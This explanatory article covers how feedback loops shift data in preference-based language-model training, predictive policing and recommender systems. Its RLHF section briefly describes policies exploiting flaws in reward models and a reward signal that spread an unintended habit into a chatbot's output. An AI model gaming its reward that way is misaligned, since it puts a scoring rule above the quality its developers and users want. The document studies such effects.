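# Labelling while the model changes: how training feedback alters the items left to review

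## How labels change the items that come next

Data labelling means attaching human judgements to examples so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. A label may be a category such as "spam", a score, or a choice between two candidate answers. Labels take time and money, so whoever trains a model has to choose which examples to send for review, and statisticians have developed many methods for doing so. Most of these methods assume a fixed source of examples, such as a stack of photographs, that labelling does not change.

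Labels change the items that come next when the model being trained also produces those items. A company that runs a chatbot collects judgements on the chatbot's answers, trains the chatbot on those judgements and then collects judgements on the new answers. Each label adds to what the company knows about today's answers, but training on it also changes the mix of answers that reviewers will see next. A ranking of which answers most deserve attention can therefore be out of date before anyone uses it.

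### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible outputs. The *item distribution* gives the probabilities with which different kinds of output come up for labelling. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human judgements to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, and their loop also describes how developers train language models on human preferences:

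1. The policy produces outputs.
2. People look at some of these outputs, usually in pairs, and record which one they prefer.
3. Developers fit a *reward model* to the recorded choices. It predicts how good people would judge an output to be, including outputs that nobody has looked at.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, shifts the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.
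5. The changed policy produces new outputs, and some of these go to reviewers.

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and a reward model predicted the rewards for the rest.

Language-model developers tend to run the loop in batches. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of an early chat model, describes five successive versions. Meta gathered new comparisons on the latest version to keep the reward model accurate for the policy's current outputs. Outputs sampled from the current version of the policy are called *on-policy data*, though Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a handbook on the method, that practitioners use the term loosely for outputs from the same family of models. Lambert also says that a typical contract with a labelling firm delivers weekly batches for about six weeks, and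 that the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. Before the contract ends, reviewers may therefore be applying a plan from the first week to a different model.

### From comparisons to a new policy

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than they gave absolute scores. To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. If r(y) is the reward model's score for output y, the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers y₁ to y₂ is

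P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(y₁) / [exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂)]

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an item's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers adjust the scores to make reviewers' recorded choices as probable as possible, which they do by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each choice. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score leaves them unchanged.

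A reward model learns from whichever comparisons reviewers happened to receive. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that such a model depends on the distribution of its training data, and that this dependence matters more when developers repeat the cycle of labelling and training. A kind of output that rarely appeared in the comparisons had little influence on the model, so the model scores it largely by extrapolating from other kinds.

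Because some guesses will be too high, a policy that chases the score alone can end up with rising scores and falling quality, a failure known as overoptimization. The usual brake is a penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. Its unit is the nat. The number β sets the strength of the brake. The developers of *Llama 2* set it at 0.01 for their two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, and they found that the penalty steadied training and reduced the exploitation of flaws in the reward model.

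### What a label is worth when nothing moves

Decision theorists measure the worth of a label by its *value of information*, which is the expected payoff of deciding with the label minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. A label that could not change the decision is therefore worth nothing. Suppose that a reviewer can accept or reject an output, that accepting gains 1 if the output is good and loses 1 if it is bad, and that rejecting gains nothing. If the output has an even chance of being good, the best decision without a label yields 0 on average. A reliable label lets the reviewer accept only when the output is good, which yields 0.5 on average, so the label is worth 0.5. If the output is 95% likely to be good, accepting it without a label already yields 0.9 on average. The label raises this to 0.95, so it is worth only 0.05.

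Christiano and colleagues wrote that they would ideally use this quantity to choose comparisons, but they left that to future work. Instead, they trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this did worse than picking pairs at random.

Gathering information often means giving up some payoff as well. The *bandit problem* isolates that trade-off. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and learns about a machine only by playing it. *Regret* is the payoff lost relative to a stated benchmark, such as always playing the best machine. If two machines pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average, ten plays on the worse one give an expected regret of 1.0.

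Two standard rules keep regret low. The *upper confidence bound* rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's average payoff and plays the machine with the highest total. A common form of the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t counts all plays so far and n counts plays of that machine. If one machine averages 0.6 after 100 plays and another averages 0.5 after 4, their totals are about 0.90 and 2.02. The gambler therefore plays the second machine, and its bonus shrinks with each further play. Under *Thompson sampling*, the gambler keeps a probability distribution over each machine's payout rate, draws one rate at random from each distribution, and plays the machine with the higher draw. With the same records, the second machine gets the higher draw about one time in three if all rates were considered equally likely at the start.

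Both rules, in their basic form, assume that each machine's payout rate stays the same whatever the gambler does, so what the gambler learned in the first hour is still useful in the tenth.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, reviewers receive a policy's outputs in batches of 1,000. Each correct decision on an item gains 0.1, and the reviewers have time to learn how to judge only one kind of item properly. Kind B is common now and kind C is very rare. After the next training update, C is common and B is very rare.

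| Kind | Items now | Worth of the knowledge now | Items after the update | Worth of the knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 200 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 400 | 40 |

An analysis that holds the item distribution fixed puts B ahead of C by 200 to 1. After the update, C is ahead by 20 to 1. Which calculation is closer to the truth depends on when the team handles its batches. If it handles one batch before the update and one after, knowledge of B returns 22 and knowledge of C returns 40.1. With two batches before the update and one after, B returns 42 and C returns 40.2. The fixed analysis is a good guide for knowledge that the team will use only before the model changes.

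The KL penalty does little to prevent a swing from 1 item to 400. A policy that fully maximises the penalised objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. In the example, the ratio of C to B grows 4,000-fold. If B and C are alternative answers to the same prompts and β is 0.01, that growth requires C's reward to exceed B's by 0.01 × ln 4,000, or about 0.083. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this means reviewers would prefer C 52 times in 100. Real training can stop long before it reaches the maximum, so the calculation shows only how large a shift the penalty allows. *Llama 2*, for example, reports training for 200 to 400 iterations and using held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

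The table also wrongly treats the growth of C as settled. If C grows because the reward model scores it too highly, a few labels on C before the update might correct the score and prevent the 400 items from appearing. Reviewers would then never make 400 correct decisions about C, but those few labels may have done more good than all the others.

### Worth as a difference between two policies

A better definition of a label's value is the expected performance of the policy trained with it minus the expected performance of the policy trained without it. Each policy is evaluated on the outputs it would itself produce after all the rounds of labelling and training that would follow.

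The direct way to compute a label's value is to train the model with and without it, but this takes a prohibitive amount of computation. With 1,000 candidate items and two possible answers to each, a planner would need 2,000 training runs and a baseline, and would have to repeat them all to average out the randomness of training. Labels also overlap in what they teach, so the value of ten labels together differs from the sum of their individual values, and there are more than 10²³ ways to pick ten items from 1,000. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), who introduced the *B-Pref* benchmark for learning from preferences, describe finding the optimal queries as computationally intractable.

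The log of a finished run can give a misleading picture of how one observation affected the model. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, considers deleting an observation and working out how the model would have ended up on the rest of the log. This keeps the later data fixed, but a learner that had not seen the observation would have gathered different data afterwards. Rege proves that the estimated effect can have the opposite sign when the learner gathers the later data anew, even in a bandit with two machines and two rounds. Rege's explanation is that a disappointing result can steer the learner to the better machine, a benefit that is missed when the log is held fixed. This fits only loosely with the paper's update rule, under which a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged, but the general mechanism is plausible.

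More detailed logs do not solve the problem in general. Rege proves that even a record of the probability of every possible continuation, and of the learner's response to each, can leave the worth of an observation undetermined, because it does not show how the environment would react to a changed learner. However, an analyst can reweight the log to mimic the changed policy if the learner affects later data only through its own choice probabilities and these are known. This condition seems to hold for a language model that answers prompts from a fixed pool, but not for an assistant whose users change what they ask. Even when it holds, rare kinds of item are a problem. To mimic the updated policy in the example above, an analyst would have to count every logged item of kind C 400 times, and a batch contains only one such item.

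Rege finds that the error shrinks with the square of the learning rate (the size of each training step), provided no choice has a probability close to zero or one. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the error in simulated robots. They split the influence of an observation into an optimization effect, which passes through the later training steps, and a sampling effect, which passes through the later data. They then removed sets of observations, retrained with newly gathered data, and checked how well estimates made with and without the sampling effect had ranked the results. On a four-legged robot, the rank correlation was 0.192 with the sampling effect and 0.191 without it. On a two-legged runner, it was 0.218 either way. A simpler method that ignores both effects reached 0.055 and 0.138, respectively.

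These results are some evidence against the worry that each label transforms the stream of items, but they are narrow. The comparison covered only two consecutive training rounds, so changes in the data had little time to build up, and correlations near 0.2 mean that even the better estimates ranked the observations poorly. Liu and colleagues leave open when the sampling effect becomes dominant. Their method also scores observations that the learner already has, whereas someone with a labelling budget must choose items before seeing their labels.

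### Three effects that people confuse

The simplest way for a record of labels to drift from the policy's actual output is through the selection of items for review. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta prepared conversations with its AI characters for annotation. The team thinned out near-duplicate prompts, limited any one character to 3% of the conversations and made sure that at least 10% of the samples were opening turns. The resulting set could therefore differ from the traffic before any training changed the model.

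Training, by contrast, changes what the model produces. When the frequency of different items changes but the correct label for each stays the same, statisticians call it *covariate shift*. The swing between B and C is an example. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets examined. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy instructions. Training of GPT-5.5 began before OpenAI found the cause, and its training data included many examples containing the words. The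 signal came from a reward designed for a style, not from individual human labels, but both affect new training data by the same route, because the reward changes the model's output and some of that output is used for training.

*Concept shift* is a change in the correct label for the same item. For example, an answer that names the head of a government can become wrong after an election. The correct label can also change when the standards of judgement change. Nie and colleagues report that the questions they asked annotators changed with user feedback, new features and the failures they observed in the model, so a response that passed one month could fail in a later month.

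Selection bias, covariate shift and concept shift need different repairs. If selection has skewed the record, a random sample of everything the policy produces will correct it. After covariate shift, the old labels are still true but cover the wrong items, so reviewers need fresh outputs from the current policy. Concept shift makes some old labels false, and adding new labels does not remove the false ones.

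### Drift from outside and from within

Each kind of shift can be *exogenous*, meaning that it happens whatever the learner does, or *endogenous*, meaning that the learner's choices cause it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an ageing population as an exogenous example, since a hospital's patients grow older with or without a predictive model. If the hospital gives extra care to patients whom a model marks as likely to return, the same medical record may lead to a different outcome than before, which is an endogenous concept shift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls the two types "intrinsic" and "performative" drift, and notes that one system may have both. A model is *performative* in this sense if deploying it changes the data on which people judge it.

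Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put the two sources into one formula. The distribution of data at time t, after the deployment of a model with parameters θ, is

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

Here D(θ), which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the distribution map in *Performative Prediction*, is the part that responds to the model. Pₜ is the part that changes by itself, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is the share that comes from Pₜ. Suppose a quarter of the items in the review queue come from human writers and the rest from the updated policy. If kind C makes up 1 in 1,000 of the human-written items and 400 in 1,000 of the policy's outputs, the queue will contain about 300 items of kind C per 1,000.

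Exogenous drift is the same under every labelling plan, so someone planning a labelling budget can compare all the plans using one forecast of next month's items. Endogenous drift depends on the plan, because different labels train different policies, so each plan needs its own forecast. A rise in kind C looks the same in a count of the queue whether the policy or the human writers caused it. A partial test of which source is responsible is to keep a copy of the old policy and run it on the new prompts. If the old copy still produces almost no C, training is the likely cause of the rise. If it now produces C as well, the prompts have changed, and it remains to be determined whether the model contributed to that change.

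## Police patrols sent where earlier patrols found crime

Predictive policing uses records of past crime to decide where police should go next. In the best-known version, software divides a city into small squares, estimates the crime rate in each, and marks the squares with the highest estimates for extra patrols. Residents report some of the crimes in the records, and officers discover others on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only in places they visit, so each forecast helps determine which crimes are recorded afterwards.

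Here the policy is the rule that allocates patrols. A patrol acts as a label because it reveals what happened in one place and nothing about the others. Patrol data can mislead a forecaster even if patrols have no effect on crime. In that respect the case is simpler than that of a chatbot, where training changes what the model writes, or a recommender system, which may change what its users want.

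### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the published algorithm of PredPol, an American company that sold patrol forecasts, on drug-crime records from the police in Oakland, California. The algorithm borrows a formula from the study of earthquakes. It estimates the crime rate in square n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μₙ is the square's long-run background rate and the sum runs over earlier recorded crimes in the square, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime adds an "aftershock" of θ further expected crimes, which fades at a speed set by ω. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

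To judge the forecasts, Lum and Isaac estimated drug crime without police data by combining a synthetic population, matched to Oakland's demographics, with a national health survey from 2011. Their estimate suggested that the rate of drug use was fairly uniform across the city. But in 2010, the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

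Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It flagged places already over-represented in the police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

In this first result, the forecasts only repeat a bias in the starting records, so there is no feedback. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime in each targeted square and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then assigned an increasingly high probability to most crime occurring in the targeted squares.

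*Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, from Lum's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), makes clear that the 20% was an assumption and that Oakland did not use the algorithm for this purpose. The estimates also assume that people commit drug crimes where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* defends this assumption by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, not sale. It adds that the feedback would appear even if the starting data were representative. A simple mathematical model supports this claim about feedback.

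### An urn with two colours

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models patrols with a *Pólya urn*, a container whose contents can change after each draw. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Each morning, one officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the next patrol goes to A.

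Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. The share of patrols that A receives in the long run is then a random draw from a Beta distribution, whose density at x is proportional to

x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1)

where a and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so a city could settle on 90% and 10% as easily as on equal shares. With many balls, the draw lands close to the starting share. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379 of them. If crime were in fact equally common in both, an urn that started from these counts would settle near 61.6% for the first area, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Further patrols would not bring it back to 50%.

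Now suppose that a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B finds one 11% of the time. If a share x of patrols goes to A, then A's expected share of newly recorded crimes is

0.10x / [0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)]

Ensign and colleagues consider it correct to allocate patrols in proportion to crime, which would give A 10/21 of them, or 47.6%. But at that split A supplies only 45.2% of the new records, because it has slightly less crime and slightly fewer patrols to find it. A larger share of the next patrols then goes to B. The same shift happens at every split, and in the long run all patrols go to B.

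The true rates stay at 10% and 11%, and each visit finds crime at the true rate for that area, so the error comes entirely from where the officer is sent. B's record grows both because B has more crime and because the officer goes there more often, but the urn counts both as evidence of crime. If the officer chose the area by tossing a fair coin each day, A's share of the records would approach the correct 47.6%.

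The runaway can be very slow. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and follows its average path, A would still receive about 41% of patrols after 1,000 recorded crimes, a number that would take one officer about 26 years to reach. Over that period, luck in the first few finds matters about as much as the difference in crime rates. The runaway is faster when the rates differ more or when the system discards old records.

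Whether the end state is a mistake depends on what the patrols are for. A department that wants only to discover as many crimes as possible should send everyone to B, where it would find 0.110 crimes per patrol, compared with 0.105 under the proportional split. In bandit terms, the urn converges on the better machine. Ensign and colleagues defend their benchmark with the case of a department that has exactly enough officers to stop all crime. But sending everyone to B would be a problem even for a department that cares only about discoveries, because it would have almost no way of noticing if crime in A later doubled.

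### Crimes that residents report

Residents' reports weaken the feedback because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. Let λ_A and λ_B be the crime rates, w_r the weight of reports in the data and w_d = 1 − w_r the weight of discoveries. If residents also report crime at its true rate, the patrol share settles where A's share of new records equals its share of patrols:

x = [w_d λ_A x + w_r λ_A] / [w_d λ_A x + w_d λ_B(1 − x) + w_r(λ_A + λ_B)]

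With equal weights and rates of 10% and 11%, this becomes x² − 22x + 10 = 0. The root between 0 and 1 is 11 − √111, or about 46.4%, so A receives 1.2 percentage points less than its correct share. Ensign and colleagues also derive an approximation, but it gives 45.5% here, which nearly doubles the shortfall. The table gives exact results for other weights and for a wider gap in crime rates.

| Weight of residents' reports | A's share of patrols, rates 10% and 11% | A's share of patrols, rates 10% and 20% |
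|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 100% (correct share) | 47.6% | 33.3% |

Even a small weight on reports keeps some patrols in A. The distortion grows with the difference in crime rates. Ensign and colleagues point out that a forecast is useful precisely when those rates differ, since a city with uniform crime has little reason to target its patrols.

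They also ran the urn on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, comparing the area with the most recorded drug incidents first with the runner-up and then with an area chosen at random. The busiest area had 609 recorded incidents and the random area had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimated daily drug incidents were much closer, at 3.69 in the busiest area, 2.82 in the runner-up and 2.36 in the random area. If patrols were divided in proportion to these estimates, the busiest area would get 56.7% of them when paired with the runner-up and 61.0% when paired with the random area.

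Ensign and colleagues ran a 1,000-day simulation 1,000 times. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each day. When only discovered crimes counted, the busiest area ended up with all the patrols in both comparisons. When reports and discoveries had equal weight, its shares (59.9% and 65.9% by the equation above) were closer to the correct ones but still wrong.

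### Dropping records from heavily patrolled areas

Ensign and colleagues propose a fix that changes only the data the forecasting software receives. The more likely a patrol was to be in an area, the more often the department should drop crimes the patrol discovered there from the data. If patrols go to A on 90% of days and to B on 10%, the department drops 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B. If the crime rates are equal, the two areas then contribute equal numbers of records on average.

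The general calculation is short. If p is the chance that the patrol goes to A, the department keeps a discovery in A with probability 1 − p and a discovery in B with probability p. The expected number of records kept per day is

- from A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)
- from B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

The factor p(1 − p) appears in both lines, so the records accumulate in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever the value of p.

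This is a version of *Horvitz-Thompson weighting*, or inverse-propensity weighting, which was published in 1952 for surveys that select people with unequal probabilities. It divides each observation by the probability of making it. A discovery in A would count 1/p times and a discovery in B 1/(1 − p) times, so their expected daily totals would be λ_A and λ_B. Multiplying both weights by p(1 − p) turns them into the probabilities of keeping a record, 1 − p and p. Dropping records at random therefore applies the same relative weights on average. Statisticians use this weighting in many other settings, including to correct samples that a learning algorithm chose for itself.

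When the data include residents' reports, Ensign and colleagues filter only the crimes that patrols discover, because the reports do not depend on where patrols went. They tested the repair on the urn model and on PredPol's algorithm, which they retrained each simulated day on the previous 180 days of data. In 300 one-year runs, the unmodified algorithm's patrol shares fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct values. With the repair, the shares were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct values.

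The repair works badly when patrols almost never visit an area. If the crime rate is 10% and a patrol visits every second day, Horvitz-Thompson weighting needs about 1,900 days of data to estimate the rate with a standard error of one percentage point. If a patrol visits one day in 1,000, the weighting needs about a million days, because each rare discovery counts 1,000 times and so changes the estimate a lot. Dropping records does not help. If patrols went to A on 999 days out of 1,000 and the crime rate was 10% in both areas, the department would keep about one record every 14 years.

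Weighting the data cannot recover the crime rate of an area that has no chance of a visit. This is a serious obstacle in practice because PredPol marked a fixed number of top-scoring squares, whereas Ensign and colleagues choose each simulated destination at random, in proportion to the forecasts. A square just below PredPol's cut-off received no directed patrols. Officers might still have driven through it, but a department could correct the data only if it knew how likely that was. The plan would therefore have to include some random patrols from the start.

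The repair also depends on discoveries tracking crime. Suppose crime is equally common in A and B, but officers in A stop more people and so record a crime on 12% of visits, compared with 10% in B. The repaired urn would settle at 54.5% for A instead of the correct 50%, because weighting corrects for how often officers were in a place but not for how they behaved there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might fail if discovered and reported crimes do not match the true rates, and that there is considerable evidence of such mismatches.

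### Field trials in Los Angeles

Researchers connected with PredPol had already tested its method on real patrols. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the algorithm with human crime analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Over 510 test days, the algorithm and an analyst each mapped squares 150 metres wide, usually twenty squares per shift, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The officers did not know that there were two kinds of map.

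The algorithm forecast crime more accurately than the analysts did. Mohler and colleagues compared the two on days when officers did not have the map under test, and they included two police divisions in Kent, England. The algorithm's squares contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as large a share of crime as the analysts' squares. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the shares were 4.7% and 2.1%.

The evidence that better forecasts reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues estimate that patrols using the algorithm's maps cut crime by 7.4% at average patrol levels, while the effect of patrols using analysts' maps was not statistically significant. In the later paper *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler put the analysts' figure at 3.5% and concede that the data cannot establish a difference between the two effects.

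The 7.4% is also unreliable because the researchers related the number of crimes each day to the minutes officers spent in the marked squares, and they did not randomise those minutes. Officers visited the squares when they had time. A day with many crimes may have left them less time, which would make patrols look effective even if they deterred nobody. The random draw permits a more direct comparison. In the Foothill division, there were 346 crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's maps and 347 on 62 days with the analysts' maps.

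Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and five of the 2015 paper's seven authors held its stock. An outside catalogue of policing research, CEBCP's *Micro Places*, nevertheless rates the trial "Very Rigorous; Effective". A separate randomised trial in Philadelphia by Ratcliffe and colleagues (2020) found that patrols in marked cars reduced property crime, but the small squares made it hard to reach adequate statistical power.

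The Los Angeles trials give less reason to fear runaway feedback than the Oakland simulation does. Their forecasts used burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and Brantingham and colleagues stress that the public, not patrolling officers, reports most of these crimes. The system therefore belongs near the bottom of the table above, where feedback does little harm, while drug arrests belong near the top. But the public's reports are also biased. Lum and Isaac note that residents' willingness to call the police varies with their trust in them, and Just Tech's *Predictive Policing Is Still Racist* cites evidence that training on victims' reports does not remove the bias.

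### The test for biased arrests

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trials to ask whether the algorithm had changed who was arrested. They found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, or in each division's total arrests. Inside the marked squares, police made more arrests with the algorithm's maps than with the analysts' maps (61 compared with 33 in Foothill, and 208 compared with 102 in Southwest). The algorithm's squares also contained more crime, and arrests per reported crime were similar or lower.

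The test addresses a narrower question than Lum and Isaac's. As Brantingham and colleagues say, it cannot show whether arrests were biased under both kinds of map. They also warn that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts use arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue. The design is also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because the algorithm trained each day on all crimes from the previous 365 days, including those from days with the analysts' maps. Any distortion that built up in this shared record could affect both groups of days, so comparing them could miss it.

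The algorithm kept selecting the same places. In Southwest, 62% of its squares were still on the map 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analysts' squares. Stable crime patterns could produce this persistence as easily as feedback could, and the trial cannot distinguish between the two.

### When patrols change crime

The urn model leaves out the purpose of a patrol, which is to prevent crime. If patrols succeed, crime falls where they go, and the drift becomes more fully endogenous because the forecasts change crime itself as well as the record of it. In Southwest, the share of crime inside the algorithm's squares fell from 4.7% to 3.9% when officers patrolled them. Chance could easily explain this difference between 46 crimes and 38, but deterrence would have the same effect. Fewer crimes in a square would lower its score and send later patrols elsewhere, so this feedback would correct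 itself. It would also mislead the forecaster, who might think a square was safe when only the patrols had made it so. For this reason, Mohler and colleagues suggest adding patrol times and locations to future models.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied both kinds of feedback in an American jurisdiction of more than a million residents where police routinely used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used to make the forecasts, which changed the squares shown on officers' maps. The software kept computing the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare squares on the maps with similar squares that were no longer shown.

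Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 marked squares. There was also suggestive evidence that they increased recorded traffic incidents, which officers often discover themselves. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the forecast. A forecast based on burglaries would tend to move patrols away from a square after a successful visit, while one based on traffic offences would tend to send them back.

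Jabri also found that patrols widened racial disparities in arrests, both for traffic incidents and for serious violent crime. This is consistent with the Los Angeles result, because Brantingham and colleagues compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, while Jabri compared places with and without directed patrols. An algorithm could send officers to places where their presence has unequal effects and still do no worse than a human analyst.

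### Use and law up to 2026

A superintendent in Kent, quoted in The Week's *Can you police by machine?*, said that the system had a good record of predicting where crimes would happen, but that it was harder to show that it had reduced crime. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing cost, and Santa Cruz in California banned predictive policing the same year. The Markup (2021) reported that independent studies remained rare because companies had not released their raw data. PredPol replied to its critics that its algorithm used no information about race, but the feedback problem illustrated by the urn arises even without such information.

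Place-based forecasting has nevertheless continued. Through freedom of information requests, the campaign group Liberty found that 14 British forces were deploying, testing or investigating predictive tools, according to Silicon UK's *Police Seek ‘Balance’ In Use Of AI To Predict Crime*. In February 2026, researchers at the University of South Florida and the police in Sarasota began a pilot that uses forecasts to help place patrols in real time, according to *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. In July 2026 the R Street Institute, an American think tank, judged in *What Works in American Policing Part 6* that the method was promising but had mixed results.

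Other systems score people instead of places. Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* describes models in Bristol that scored thousands of adults and children. Laperruque's *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that flags vehicles for stops because of their travel patterns. The same sampling problem arises here, since officers who stop only flagged cars learn nothing about the rest.

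Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. The ban generally does not cover forecasts of where crime will occur. In Britain, Liberty's *Policing / Predictive policing* calls for an overarching law on police technology and a regulator with the power to enforce it.

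## Recommender systems that change their users' interests

A recommender system chooses which films, songs, products or videos to show each user and learns from what the user does next. Its policy is the rule that picks the items, and each click serves as a label. The patrol urn distorted only the record of crime, but a recommender may also cause an endogenous concept shift by changing the interests it is meant to learn, because people can come to like what they often see.

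*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between "echo chamber" and "filter bubble", which are often used interchangeably. An *echo chamber* is the effect of repeated exposure on a user's interest, which can go up or down. A *filter bubble* is the limited selection of content that the system serves. A user whose interests never change can therefore be in a filter bubble without being in an echo chamber.

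### A model of interest

Let μₜ(a) be a user's interest in item a at time t, where an item can also be a whole category, such as football news. In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the user clicks on a displayed item with probability

φ(μ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, an interest of 1 gives 73%, and an interest of 5 gives 99%. Each display then changes the interest by an amount δ(a):

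- after a click, μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) + δ(a)
- after a display without a click, μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) − δ(a)

If δ is 0.01 and interest is 1, the next display raises interest by 0.0046 on average. Higher interest makes a click more likely, and a click raises interest further. When interest is below zero, the same rule drives it down. Interest in items the system does not display stays the same.

### Weak and strong degeneracy

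Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. They measure the distance ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ by squaring the change in each item's interest, adding the squares and taking the square root. Interests are *weakly degenerate* if, with probability 1,

lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞

so that the distance passes every bound at some time, though it may shrink again afterwards. They are *strongly degenerate* if, with probability 1,

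lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞

so that the distance eventually stays above every bound. If interest has a floor and a ceiling, degeneracy means approaching one of them.

The two main theorems concern a single item that the system displays again and again without end. Let F(μ, x) be the probability that the next change in interest is at most x when interest is μ. The first theorem guarantees weak degeneracy if there is some level μ∘ such that

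- F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ μ∘
- F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ∘

The theorem requires that interest above the level always has some chance of rising and that interest below it always has some chance of falling. It also requires F to be continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ, which rules out a positive chance that interest doesn't change.

The proof treats interest as a random walk. From any point inside an interval, however wide, a long enough run of outward steps would take the walk out, and such a run has at least some small positive probability p. The chance of staying inside through k successive runs of that length is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so the walk eventually leaves every interval.

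The second theorem guarantees strong degeneracy under two further conditions. No step may exceed some fixed size c, and the average step must be greater than some ε > 0 when interest is high enough and less than −ε when it is low enough. Far from the centre, the walk then drifts outward and has a better than even chance of never coming back. If it does come back, the first theorem ensures that it leaves again and has another such chance, so it eventually leaves for good.

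We can learn little about real users from weak degeneracy alone, because it sets no time limit. In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowers interest, as it might for someone who has had enough of a subject. They apply the second theorem to every item, but it does not hold for these items because their average step is back towards zero. With δ = −0.01, interest would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. It would still pass 1 eventually, by the first theorem, but starting from zero this would take more than 10²⁰ displays on average.

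### The linear case

Without randomness, the simplest version of the model is

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

where k is the proportional growth per display and b is a constant push. If k is not zero, the solution is

μₜ = (μ₀ + b/k)(1 + k)^t − b/k

If a user's interest starts at 1 and grows by 1% per display (k = 0.01), with no constant term (b = 0), it reaches 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, after 500 displays. If k is −0.01 instead, it falls to about 0.007. The constant term sets a tipping point at −b/k. With k = 0.01 and b = −0.02, the tipping point is 2, so a user who starts at 1 is below it and ends near −143.

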